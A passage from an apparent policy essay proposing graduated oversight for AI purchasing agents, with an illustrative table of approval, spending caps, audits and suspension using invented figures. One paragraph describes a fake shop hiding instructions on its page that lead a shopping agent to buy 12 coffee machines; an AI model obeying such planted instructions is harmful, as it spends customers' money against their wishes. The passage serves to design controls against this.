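
Finally, for an agent's record to justify looser control, the agent and its conditions have to stay the same. Three thousand orders for cat food are little evidence of how well an agent books flights. A new model or tool makes the old record much less useful. Fraud is also deliberate, so an agent could have a perfect record until someone opens a fake shop designed to fool it.

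### A purchasing agent, from first payment to suspension

The following scheme is an illustration with invented numbers, and no regulator has adopted it. A company runs an agent that buys household goods for consumers. A separate payment company enforces the limits, so the agent can't waive them.

| Move | Who decides | Evidence | Appeal | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Customers approve every payment** | The law, for all new agents | None needed, because the agent has no record | The company can ask the regulator for a looser start, based on test results | When the agent earns a cap |
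| **2. The agent can spend up to £50 at a time and £200 a week per customer** | The regulator, and each customer who opts in | An outside auditor finds no errors in 3,000 purchases from a period of at least six weeks | To an independent tribunal, if the regulator refuses | After a year, or immediately if the model or tools change |
| **3. The agent loses the cap, and customers approve every payment again** | The payment company at once; the regulator confirms or reverses this within 14 days | Ten customers report wrong payments with the same cause | The company has five days to ask the tribunal for a hearing, held within 21 days; approval stays in force | After 14 days if the regulator hasn't confirmed it; otherwise when the agent passes a new audit |
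| **4. The agent can't make payments** | The regulator | The company's records leave out errors that appear in the payment company's records | As in move 3; the suspension stays in force | After six months, unless the tribunal extends it; the agent then returns to move 1 |

**Earning the cap.** The company starts with 250 customers who each make two purchases a week, so it takes six weeks to reach 3,000. The auditor compares each purchase with what the customer asked for, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each. A larger company would have more than 3,000 purchases after six weeks, and the auditor would check a random sample of 3,000. The company gets two attempts a year.

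The business then grows to 10,000 customers and 20,000 purchases a week. At an error rate of 0.1%, about 20 purchases a week would be wrong, costing at most £1,000 in total. That is a tolerable risk if the company refunds its customers. But one fault that affected every customer in the same week could cost £2 million, even with the cap. The record can't rule out such a fault, which is why the payment company can remove the cap without waiting for the regulator.

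A fake shop advertises a £45 coffee machine and hides instructions on the page for shopping agents to buy it. An agent buys 12 in an afternoon before the payment company starts requiring approval for purchases again. The company reports the problem and refunds the £540. Requiring approval protects customers while the company works on a fix, and there is little reason to fine it as well.

The 14-day deadline is the riskiest part of the scheme. It stops a private company from restricting a competitor's agent indefinitely on weak evidence, but an overworked regulator might miss the deadline and let a faulty agent start spending again. California avoids this by keeping a restriction until the company has fixed the problem, but a slow official can then keep a good product off the market.

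**Hiding errors.** The company fixes the fault and earns back its cap. Later, the agent orders the wrong goods for 40 customers, and a manager deletes their complaints from the file that goes to the auditor. The payment company's refund records show that complaints are missing. The regulator suspends the agent's payments but still lets it search and compare prices. Requiring approvals again would be milder, but the company writes the approval requests and keeps the records, and the regulator can no longer trust it to do either honestly.

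The suspension also has to make reporting a fault a better choice than hiding it. Suppose a company that reports a fault goes back to approvals, which costs it £10,000 a week for six weeks, while a company caught hiding one is suspended, which costs it £50,000 a week for 26 weeks. Reporting then costs £60,000 and being caught costs £1.3 million, so hiding the fault pays only if the chance of being caught is below about 5%.

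The scheme is hardest on small companies. One with 20 customers would need 75 weeks to reach 3,000 purchases, and it would probably have changed the agent's model by then. The agent's supplier could combine the records of all the small companies that use it, but only if the companies use the same model, tools and settings.
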